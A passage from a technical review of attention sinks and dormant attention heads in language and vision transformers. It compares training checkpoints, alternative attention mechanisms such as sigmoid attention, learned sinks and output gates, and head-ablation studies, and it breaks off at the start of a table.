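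The lemma applies only when the output is small, so it does not cover heads that broadcast. To distinguish a broadcast from a no-op, Fesser and colleagues compare the sink's value norm with those of other tokens and measure the stable rank of the matrix whose rows are the head's outputs at each position. The stable rank is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 when all rows point in nearly the same direction, as they do when a head broadcasts.

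They tested both kinds in small trained models. In the no-op task, positions that required no update gave the sink 99.3 per cent of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2 per cent. The sink's value state had a norm of 0.063, against 7.87 for ordinary tokens. The loss did not cover the sink's own position, so the first step of Ran-Milo's proof cannot explain why this value state was small. The mean squared error after several changes shows what the sink did:

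| Change to the trained head | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value state to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value state | 0.500 |
| Redirect attention from the sink to other tokens | 0.144 |

The head depended on its attention to the sink but not on anything the sink contributed. The broadcast task, in which a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position, gave the opposite result. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value state in the second layer with one from another sequence, the model's output moved towards the correct answer for that other sequence's selected token, and the error against this answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23.

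No-op and broadcast sinks also occur in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Sinks in its early and middle layers mostly had value norms below a fifth of the ordinary level, while many in deeper layers had ordinary norms and a stable rank near 1. In pretrained image models, zeroing the value states of no-op sinks barely changed the final patch vectors, but zeroing those of broadcast sinks changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value state with one from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value state. Broadcast sinks therefore seem to act like a fixed bias, adding largely the same vector to every image.

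*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies language models that process several kinds of input, such as images and sound. Sinks in these models have smaller value states than other tokens, but the paper proposes that these small value states still act as a bias shared by all positions.

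## When dormant heads form during the training of language models

Mutual reinforcement is a theory about training, so testing it requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Meta doesn't publish these for its Llama models, so Guo and colleagues used OLMo-7B-0424, which has public checkpoints.

### Attention, value states and logits in OLMo

The measurements come from layer 24, with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." They cover every 500th training step up to step 10,000, then steps 25,000 and 50,000, and then every 50,000th step until 449,000, close to the end of training.

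OLMo has no start token, and its two sinks on this phrase were the first word ("Summer") and a period. In pretraining experiments by Barbero and colleagues, models without a start token also formed a sink at the first token, only slightly weaker than usual. Models that had always seen a start token in training lost their sink when the researchers removed that token.

In OLMo, the share of attention on the two sinks, averaged over the layer's heads, rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value states of all tokens shrank at first. Most then levelled off, but those of the sinks kept shrinking between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and ended far below the rest. Over the same steps, the gap between the first token's logit and the others widened. This wider gap barely changed the attention weights because softmax saturates. Raising a share from 0.9 to 0.99 requires the gap to grow by 2.4.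 The length of the first token's residual vector grew linearly throughout training.

The theory also predicts that all non-trigger tokens end up with nearly the same logit on the sink. To test this on the trained model, Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens to the phrase, one at a time, and compared the last token's query with every key. Across all heads in layer 24, the logits on the first token and the period varied much less than those on the other tokens.

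They compared the theorem, the small transformer and OLMo as follows:

| Property | Theorem | Small transformer | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap grows logarithmically | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Sink's value norm falls steadily | yes | yes | yes |
| Sink's residual norm grows linearly | inconclusive | yes | yes |
| Logits on the sink are nearly equal | yes | yes | yes |

Because one phrase is a small sample, they repeated the measurements on 128 Wikipedia samples, each cut to eight tokens. For each head and sample, they treated the two tokens that received the most attention as the sinks. These two received nearly all the attention in almost every case, and the first token was almost always one of them. Evenly spread attention would give the top two tokens a combined score of about 0.59 on this measure, so the result is less striking than it looks, but it is still far from what chance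 would produce.

One difference from the single phrase is that, on the Wikipedia samples, only the first token had an unusually small value state. The second sink's value state settled at a size similar to those of the other tokens. Some of these second sinks may simply have been relevant words, since the procedure always picks two sinks.

The eight-token text is also very short. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a later model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fewer heads passed a fixed threshold for attention weight on the first token as the text got longer. The values near 1 in layer 24 may therefore be lower on a full page of text.

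### What the OLMo curves can establish

The early rise in attention, the later fall in value norms and the nearly equal logits all agree with the theory. Logarithmic growth is harder to confirm. Guo and colleagues describe the growth between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as approximately logarithmic, but their schedule includes only four checkpoints in that range, and many slowly rising curves would fit four points.

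A bigger problem is that the first token's logits and value state can change together without either driving the other. In layer 24, the token's key and value state both come from the same normalized residual vector. If earlier layers turn that vector towards a fixed direction, the token's logits can rise while its value state shrinks, with no feedback between them inside the head. To distinguish feedback from this shared cause, researchers could hold the first token's value norm constant from some checkpoint onwards and see whether the logit gap stops growing.

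*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to such a test with an intervention on Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints. The intervention takes a head from a checkpoint before the model gained some ability and replaces its attention weights with those from a later checkpoint, while keeping its original value states. Many of the heads where this swap had the largest effects behaved as sinks. Moving attention to the first token thus seems to affect the model even without the later value states, possibly because it reduces the output of a head that was interfering with the predictions. The study aimed to find heads that had learned something new, so it excluded every head whose attention to the first token had risen at all positions.

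*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence on the order of events. It followed Pythia models through 13 checkpoints and calculated how much each head's attention matrix, applied repeatedly, could temporarily amplify a signal. In 202 of 213 sink heads where this amplification collapsed, the sink formed before the collapse or together with it. However, amplification is a different measure from the value norm, and the count of 202 does not separate heads where the sink formed first from those where both happened together.

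### Copying heads come first, sinks later

A single layer may give a misleading picture of when a whole model forms its sinks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examined every layer of three models at ten checkpoints each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. It counted heads whose attention to the first token was at least 30 times a baseline for other positions. The counts by layer for two of the models give these totals:

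| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 | 11% |
| Pythia 1B | 21 | 30% |
| Pythia 1B | 300 | 58% |
| OLMo 1B | 52 | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 117 | 7% |
| OLMo 1B | 264 | 70% |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 | 81% |

The share rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but jumped in OLMo 1B. The jump occurred between two neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, so the increase may have been spread over many tokens. The criterion is also fairly loose. If the baseline is the average attention to the other tokens, a head can meet the criterion in a 256-token sequence by giving the first token about 11 per cent of its attention, and such a head is not necessarily dormant.

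Sinks appeared first in the middle of these networks and spread outwards. OLMo 1B had its first sink in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens, but none in layer 2 until 264 billion tokens. The sinks in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* also emerged in the middle-to-late layers. So the early rise that Guo and colleagues saw in layer 24 may not occur in the layers near OLMo's input.

Induction heads formed much earlier than most sinks. OLMo 1B had them at 23 billion tokens but took 264 billion for half of its heads to become sinks. For OLMoE the figures are 20 and 419 billion, though its induction heads may have formed earlier, since 20 billion is its earliest public checkpoint. According to the theory, a head needs a sink only once its value states are useful elsewhere, which gives a reason for the order but doesn't explain why the delay is tenfold or more.

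Some of the early induction heads later became sinks. The overlap between the first induction heads and the final ones (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was only 0.29 to 0.33. For groups of equal size, this means that about half of the early heads were still induction heads at the end. Group ablation showed that the copying task no longer depended on the early heads that had become sinks, but still depended on others that had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token.

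This is a change from active to dormant during training, and an ablation supports it. But the test used random tokens with one repeated pair, so a head that no longer helps on that test might still be active on code or some other kind of text.

### Heads that become active again

In the first version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues classified the heads of OLMo 2 7B at 109 checkpoints by the output-norm ratio $r_h$ on MMLU questions. Before 5 billion tokens, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the heads were dormant, or about one of the model's 1,024. The share peaked near 55 billion tokens, dropped slightly around 2 trillion, and was 16.5 per cent at the end, or about 169 heads. The learning-rate schedule did not explain these changes.

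The low share at the start is partly a result of the measure. The heads of an untrained network have random weights and produce outputs of similar norm, so almost none fall below half of their layer's average. The measure can also miss dormancy later in training. If all 32 heads of a layer have outputs of norm 0.5, each has a ratio of 1 to the layer's average and none counts as dormant. This may be one reason why 16.5 per cent seems low compared with layer 24 of the earlier OLMo, where sinks received nearly all the attention.

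Head 13 in layer 15 became dormant early in training and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that such a reversal is unexpected because mutual reinforcement should keep a dormant head dormant.

The reversal could result from how dormancy is measured. Because $r_h$ is relative to the layer's average, head 13 would count as active again if the other heads' outputs shrank, even if its own output stayed the same. A head could also cross the threshold if a few more tokens in the MMLU format triggered it, even if it stayed dormant at all other tokens.

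Even a real reversal would be compatible with the theory under some conditions. The theory expects a head to stay dormant only while its output would worsen the prediction. In a large model, other layers can change so that the output becomes useful. The gradient then points the other way and lowers the logit on the sink. Let $a$ be the sink's share of the attention, $v_s$ its value state and $\bar v$ the weighted average of the other value states. The effect of the sink's logit $s$ on the head's output is

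$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s} = a(1-a)\,(v_s - \bar v).$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 at a share of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.95 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The gradient pushing a strongly dormant head to become active is therefore small but not zero, and Adam enlarges small gradients that keep pointing the same way. Theorem 2 doesn't imply that dormancy is permanent, since its points of lowest loss include weak sinks as well as strong ones.

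The reversal is therefore evidence against the stronger claim that a head can never leave the loop once it has entered. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* may contain another case. The sink that appeared in layer 4 of OLMo 1B at 10 billion tokens was gone at 52 billion, when no head in the model met the criterion. But a head near the threshold could produce this pattern without changing much.

Measuring head 13's attention, value states and absolute output norm at each checkpoint would show whether it really changed. Ablating it before and after the reversal would show whether the model's performance had come to depend on it. The later version of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' study omits the checkpoint analysis and examines model size and fine-tuning instead.

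### What fine-tuning changes

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers and then on preferences between answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared OLMo 2 7B with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO), and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also compared two Llama models and Qwen2.5 7B with their instruction-tuned versions.

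Every head in each model was scored on several measures, including first-token weight and output norm. The models' score distributions were then compared using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The fine-tuned models were closest to their own base models on every measure, with distances close to zero. Fine-tuning therefore seems to barely change the overall amount of dormancy.

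The number of heads a model can do without changed more. The table gives the largest share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original, using whichever measure worked best. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests the ability to identify what a pronoun refers to.

| Model | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
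| OLMo 2 7B | 8.3% | 22.7% | 16.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 19.0% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B after DPO | 20.6% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 19.5% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 13.0% | 25.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.5% | 28.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 5.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% |

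The share rose on all three benchmarks in Llama 3.2 3B and fell on all three in Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, it more than doubled on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning but fell slightly on PIQA. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the researchers tried only seven thresholds per measure and a small change in accuracy can decide whether a threshold passes. The results don't suggest that fine-tuning generally makes heads more or less dispensable.

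Similar score distributions also do not prove that the same heads stay dormant. If two heads swapped scores during fine-tuning, one becoming active and the other dormant, the distribution would not change. Comparing each head's score on the same input before and after fine-tuning would reveal such swaps.

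## Models that give heads another way to switch off

Changing the attention mechanism before training is a stronger test of why heads form sinks than fine-tuning, which leaves the mechanism unchanged. If softmax heads use the first token because they have no other way to become dormant, a model that gives them another way should lose both the attention sink and the value-state drain. Its heads should still be active on inputs where their specialised work is useful and dormant on others.

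Researchers have trained language models with three kinds of off switch for attention heads: attention weights that need not sum to one, a built-in sink that has no value state, and a gate on each head's output. They usually report attention to the first token and overall performance, but say much less about value norms and which inputs activate a head.

### Attention weights that need not sum to one

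Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, applied to each logit separately:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\, v_j.$$

In sigmoid attention, each weight lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the others, so a head can become dormant by lowering all its logits. If 100 tokens have logits of −7.6, their weights add up to only 0.05. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a softmax head that gives these tokens the same total weight needs a sink token to receive the other 0.95.

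Their sink metric is the percentage of heads whose first-token weight exceeds a threshold. For attention weights that do not sum to one, they first divided each weight by the total at its position. The results for their small models were:

| Attention weights | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by their sum during training | 30.2% | 3.74 |

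The last row uses the same sigmoid function but again requires the weights to sum to one, and the sinks return. The constraint on the sum therefore causes the sinks, and the exponential in softmax is not essential. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this constraint reduced the metric from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and produced no massive activations, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

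These numbers do not show whether the sigmoid heads are ever dormant. Dividing by the total hides how large the weights are, so a head whose weights add up to 0.01 gets the same score as one whose weights add up to 5 in the same proportions. The ReLU head that Ran-Milo trained is better evidence, because it was dormant away from the trigger while putting almost no attention on the first token, but its task required it to be dormant there.

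### A built-in sink without a value state

A smaller change keeps softmax and adds one term to its denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_i} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value state, so that share adds nothing to the head's output. In the simplest version, $b_i$ is always zero, which adds the constant 1 to the denominator. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead learn one number $b$ for each head. Gu and colleagues learned a key $k^*$ for each head, so that $b_i = q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}$ varies with the current token.

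With the constant version, 100 tokens whose logits are zero still receive 99 per cent of the attention together. To become dormant, the head must lower all 100 logits to about −7.5. With a learned $b$ of 7.5, the head is dormant when the logits are zero and becomes active when at least one rises far enough.

Gu and colleagues compared several built-in components, again in small models:

| Built-in component | Heads with a sink on it | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
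|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Key, with the value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

A built-in key moved the sink away from the first token, whereas a built-in value alone had almost no effect. Massive activations disappeared in both models with a built-in key. The heads therefore needed something to attend to, but it did not have to contain any information.

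They then gave the built-in key a fixed value state and varied its norm. This tests one half of mutual reinforcement directly, since training cannot shrink a fixed value state. With the vector along a single coordinate, the results were:

| Norm of the fixed value state | Heads with a sink on the built-in key | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
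| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

The validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72. A vector spread evenly over all coordinates gave a similar pattern. Heads thus avoid a sink with a large value state and attend to the first token again, where training can still reduce the value state.

This result supports the claim that a small value state attracts attention. It goes beyond the theorem of Guo and colleagues, in which the size of a constant value state makes no difference. In a deep model, a large fixed vector can disturb later layers.

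### When the first token remains the sink

A learned sink does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism for very long texts in which a small extra component selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query. The heads then attend only to those 2,048 tokens. Even when the component was not forced to include the first block, it selected it with high probability in all layers and heads.

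Lai and colleagues added a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. In some heads, the learned sink took most of the surplus attention. In several others, especially those that gave the learned sink little attention, the first token remained the main sink. The learned sink did not consistently improve perplexity on tests based on software and agent tasks, so they left it out of their final design.

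The difference between the two designs may explain why the built-in key in Gu and colleagues' models removed first-token sinks completely. A gpt-oss sink has the same logit at every position, while a key's logit depends on the current query. A head that should be dormant at one token and active at the next can use the first token's key to raise or lower the sink's logit directly. With a constant sink logit, it has to change the logits of all the other tokens instead. But the models also differ greatly in size and training, so testing this explanation would require both kinds of sink in the same model.

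### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left softmax unchanged and multiplied the head's output by a gate:

$$o_i' = g_i\, o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i).$$

Each head has its own learned vector $w$, and $x_i$ is the normalized residual vector at the current position. When $g_i$ is close to zero, the head is dormant regardless of where it attends. A finer-grained version has a separate gate for each coordinate of the output.

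The finer gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the share fell from 83 to 4 per cent. Qiu and colleagues compared variants of the gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU |
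|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| 48 query heads per layer instead of 32 | 5.953 | 58.5% |
| One gate for each head | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| One gate for each coordinate of each head | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| One gate for each coordinate, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| A vector added to the output instead of a gate | 5.821 | 60.1% |
| A gate on each coordinate of the value states | 5.820 | 59.2% |

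Adding one gate per head lowered perplexity more than adding 16 query heads, even though the gates added only 1.6 million parameters and the query heads added 201 million. Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model diverged without gates but reached a perplexity of 7.08 with them.

The table gives only limited support for the idea that the models improved because their heads could switch off cleanly. A gate shared by all heads cannot switch off one head while leaving another active, yet it achieves about 85 per cent of the largest reduction in perplexity. Adding a vector achieves 77 per cent, although this cannot scale a head's output to zero. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between the value matrix and the output matrix, which otherwise act as a single linear map.

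Gating the value states removed massive activations but left attention sinks in place. A value gate scales a token's value by the same amount for every later position that attends to it, so a head still needs a sink to be dormant at one position and active at the next. Bu and colleagues obtained more even attention with a value gate on the Bigram-Backcopy task, but for this reason their result may not carry over to language models.

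An attention map alone can't show whether a gated head is dormant. When its gate is closed, the head may attend to any token without affecting the residual stream, so researchers must measure the gate itself.

### Heads as experts

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, which compares heads to experts and treats the sink as a gate, extends the comparison to learned sinks and output gates:

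| Mechanism | Gate at position $i$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | $1 - a_{i1}$ | Llama 3, Qwen3 |
| Learned sink | $\sigma\big(\log \sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} - b\big)$ | gpt-oss |
| Output gate | $\sigma(w \cdot x_i)$ | Qwen3-Next |

These gates are independent of each other, so all the heads in a layer can be active at once, or none. The router in a typical mixture-of-experts model instead selects a fixed number of experts for each token.

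The paper defines a head's importance as its average gate over all tokens in a batch $T$, and a layer's imbalance as the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean:

$$\text{Imp}_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} G_i^{(h)}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\text{std}(\text{Imp}_1,\dots,\text{Imp}_H)}{\text{mean}(\text{Imp}_1,\dots,\text{Imp}_H)}.$$

Equal scores give an imbalance of zero. A layer whose four heads score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an imbalance of about 1.15.

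In Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, a few heads had high scores and many had low ones. The paper calls this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models that come to rely on a few experts. The imbalance was greater in larger models and grew during training. It grew sharply at first in models with output gates, which work from the start, and more gradually in models with standard softmax or a learned sink. Unequal activity therefore does not depend on first-token sinks.

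For standard softmax, the paper proposes that the first token's value state shrinks first, then the sink forms, then the gate begins to work, and finally the heads collapse. Guo and colleagues' measurements of OLMo fit this order poorly, because attention to the sinks rose early and their value states kept shrinking long afterwards. The paper allows that the stages may develop together, which fits mutual reinforcement better than a strict sequence.

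"Collapse" may also be too strong a word for these scores. They come from 500 problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. A head that acts only on program code would score low on these problems, as would one that is fully active but only at every twentieth token.

### Training heads to share the work

To spread the work more evenly, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* adds a penalty to the training loss:

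$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_{l} H\, \text{CV}_l^2.$$

Here $l$ runs over the layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The study trained models of three sizes on educational web text, with 20 tokens for each parameter. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks changed as follows when the penalty was added:

| Attention | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion |
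|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 39.54 → 40.82 | 42.59 → 43.35 | 45.46 → 46.83 |
| Learned sink | 40.31 → 41.11 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 46.35 → 46.50 |
| Output gate | 40.43 → 41.35 | 42.69 → 43.98 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

The gains range from 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points. Individual benchmarks are noisy at this scale, and some scores fell. Prediction error on held-out text is less noisy, and it decreased slightly in all nine comparisons. In the largest standard model, it went from 0.7243 to 0.7198 bits per byte.

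When the same penalty was applied to the pretrained Qwen3 8B, the important heads stayed important and the gates of the other heads opened too, so nearly every head ended up with a high importance score. To avoid this, the study exempted the most important heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned this way averaged 59.0 on reasoning tasks and 44.0 on long texts, compared with 56.5 and 40.5 when fine-tuned without the penalty.

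These results suggest that some rarely active heads could contribute more, but not that dormancy is harmful in itself. The penalty equalises averages over a batch, so it still allows each head to be dormant most of the time, with different heads active at different times.

### Gated vision models shift to broadcasting

Fesser and colleagues tested output gates in vision transformers, where they could count no-op and broadcast sinks separately. They also gave the model a second route for broadcasting, which they call a global pathway. In each layer it combines all positions into one vector and returns that vector to each position in a chosen amount:

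$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W' g.$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, and the gate $\gamma_i$ determines how much position $i$ receives, so no position has to attract attention from all the others.

They added the pathway to a two-layer model trained on their broadcast task. The model hardly used it, and one token in the second layer still received 91 per cent of the attention. They then penalised the share of the attention output that was identical at all positions. The broadcasting moved to the new pathway, the most attention any token received fell to 6 per cent, and the task error stayed almost the same. A model may therefore keep its sinks even when it has an alternative, which could also help explain the first-token sinks in MiniMax's pilot model.

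Next they trained four versions of a large vision transformer on images without labels. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, which tests object recognition, and on ADE20K, which requires labelling the regions of a picture:

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2% |
| Output gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6% |
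| Global pathway with penalty | – | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1% |
| Gates and global pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7% |

Gates eliminated the no-op sinks, as the theory predicts, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Someone counting sinks from attention maps alone might have concluded that gates create them. The version with the fewest broadcast sinks performed worst, so the number of sinks is a poor measure of a model's quality.

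Language models with gates may undergo a similar shift. Qiu and colleagues measured attention to the first token, so their measurement would not include a broadcast sink at another position. They noticed that the gate in the last layer strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens, which could reflect such sinks or ordinary retrieval of relevant words.

### Whether heads still respond to the kind of text

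None of these studies shows a language model without attention sinks in which a head is active on one domain and dormant on another. Qiu and colleagues come closest, with evidence about single tokens. They describe their gate values as sparse (many are near zero) and dependent on the query. This agrees with the prediction that heads remain selective, but they do not connect a head's activity to code, prose or any other kind of text.

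*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* plots the average gate of each head on several datasets, for one layer of its two-billion-parameter models. Without the balancing penalty, the same few heads were active on every dataset, whereas with it, activity was more even and varied with the dataset. This suggests that heads can specialise by domain when training encourages the model to use them evenly, but does not support such specialisation under ordinary training. The plot covers only one layer, though, and Guo and colleagues found that even neighbouring heads can respond to code in opposite ways.

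The value-state drain also needs a more direct test. Researchers could compare the first token's value norm in otherwise identical models with and without an off switch. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* finds small first-token value states in models with standard softmax and argues that shrinking them is unnecessary in a model with a learned sink. Gu and colleagues use fixed vectors to show that heads attend less to a sink with a large value state.

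Gated models would make the missing domain test fairly simple, because the gate measures how open a head is at each token. Researchers could average each head's gate over samples of code and of encyclopedia prose, then zero-ablate the heads whose averages differ most and measure the change in loss on both kinds of text. If a head's gate was open on code and closed on prose, and removing the head raised the loss only on code, it would be an active-dormant head without an attention sink.

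## Whether a head that attends to the first token is really doing nothing

Most language models have no explicit gate, so researchers must infer a head's activity from other measurements. They often take a high attention weight on the first token to mean that the head is doing nothing. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this assumption. They scored every head of 14 models in 12 ways, zeroed the heads that each score marked as inactive, and checked whether the models could still answer exam questions.

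### Twelve scores for inactivity

For an input of $N$ tokens, a head's first-token weight $w$ and output norm $n$ are

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i1}, \qquad n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|o_i\|.$$

A head counts as inactive if $w$ is above a chosen threshold or, on the other measure, if $n$ is below one. These are two of six basic scores:

| Score | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| First-token weight | high |
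| Entropy of the attention weights, averaged over positions | low |
| Norm of the first token's value state | low |
| Norm of the value states, averaged over all tokens | low |
| Norm of the output at the last position | low |
| Norm of the output, averaged over all positions | low |

Entropy is low when a head concentrates its attention on a few tokens, whichever tokens they are. Each score also has a layer-relative version, which is the score divided by its average over all heads in the layer, so there are 12 scores in total. The ratio $r_h$ from the earlier sections is the layer-relative output norm.

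The scores mark quite different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 100 web texts and set the thresholds so that each score marked about 10 per cent of the heads. Layer-relative first-token weight agreed fairly well with the basic version. For each of the other ten scores, fewer than 19 per cent of the heads it marked also had a high first-token weight, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

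### Zeroing inactive heads question by question

In the main experiment, the models answered MMLU questions, each preceded by five worked examples. For every question, the researchers scored all the heads and zeroed those beyond the threshold, so the set of zeroed heads changed from one question to the next. They tried seven thresholds for each score, meant to mark between 0 and 30 per cent of the heads in steps of five points. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original:

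| Model | Chosen by first-token weight | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B after DPO | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Layer-relative output norm was the best score for eight of the 14 models. First-token weight was the best for three, by at most 1.2 percentage points. The averages showed a similar gap on two other benchmarks, PIQA (10.0 against 21.4 per cent) and WinoGrande (6.9 against 14.5 per cent).

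The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because it sets one score against the best of eleven for each model. The averages also depend on the choice of models. Four of the 14 are versions of OLMo 2, where first-token weight does especially badly. Across the other ten, the averages are 5.9 and 10.3 per cent, still a clear difference but much smaller.

First-token weight does not reliably identify inactive heads in OLMo 2 models because they also use other tokens as sinks. To mark 15 per cent of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.077. A head that gives the first token 8 per cent of its attention could be using the other 92 per cent in any way. Marking the same share of heads on PIQA took a threshold of 0.265 and selected heads in different parts of the network, including more than half of those in layer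 3. On MMLU, the marked heads included more than 60 per cent of those in layer 23. The thresholds for layer-relative output norm stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three benchmarks, and the share of heads marked in each layer was similar across them.

### Why the attention pattern and the output can disagree

A head can have a small output without an attention sink at the first token, because it can use other sinks or have small value states everywhere. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show examples of heads with a sink at the first token, at the second token, or at two tokens, all of which count as inactive under the layer-relative output norm.

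A first-token sink isn't enough to show that a head is doing nothing, because some sinks have larger value states than others. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* compared the sink's value state with a typical one in the same head and found a median norm ratio between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the model. Suppose ordinary value states have norm 10 and a head gives the sink 95 per cent of its attention. The attention map looks the same at either ratio, but the sink adds a vector of norm 0.48 at a ratio of 0.05 and one of norm 2.85 at 0.30, which is more than a quarter of the length of an ordinary value state.

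*Contribution Weights* proposes a measure that takes direction into account as well. The contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j).$$

The contributions at each position sum to one, and a token whose value state points against the output has a negative contribution. In the example from the first section, a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to a sink with a value norm of 0.1, and 5 per cent to tokens with value norms of 10. If those tokens' value states all point the same way and the sink's value state points the opposite way, the output has norm $0.5 - 0.095 = 0.405$ and the sink's contribution is −23 per cent.

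The measure was tested by setting the value states of selected ordinary tokens to zero in four language models. Contributions predicted the effect on perplexity better than attention weights did. Attention weights multiplied by the norm of the value state fell between the two, so the value state's length and direction both help show which tokens matter.

### What "12 per cent inactive" means

The 12.2 per cent figure is an average over questions. In a model with 1,024 heads, it corresponds to about 125 inactive heads per question. The group changes from question to question, though not completely at random. In the earlier counts, at most one head in any 1,024-head model was dormant on every MMLU question, so the result does not mean that developers could permanently delete 12 per cent of the heads.

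Using output norms to decide which heads' outputs to discard doesn't easily save computation either, because the model must first compute each output to find its norm.

Accuracy is also a fairly insensitive measure. On MMLU, a 1 per cent margin allows about 140 additional errors, and a change in the model's probabilities affects accuracy only if it changes which of the four answers ranks highest. Each answer requires only one pass through the model. When a model writes a long text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so wrongly zeroing one head could degrade everything that follows. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test long text generation.

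### The token, the attention to it and the vector read from it

Even when a head's output is small, the sink may still matter to the model. Three claims about its role are easy to confuse, and each calls for a different experiment:

| Claim | Experiment |
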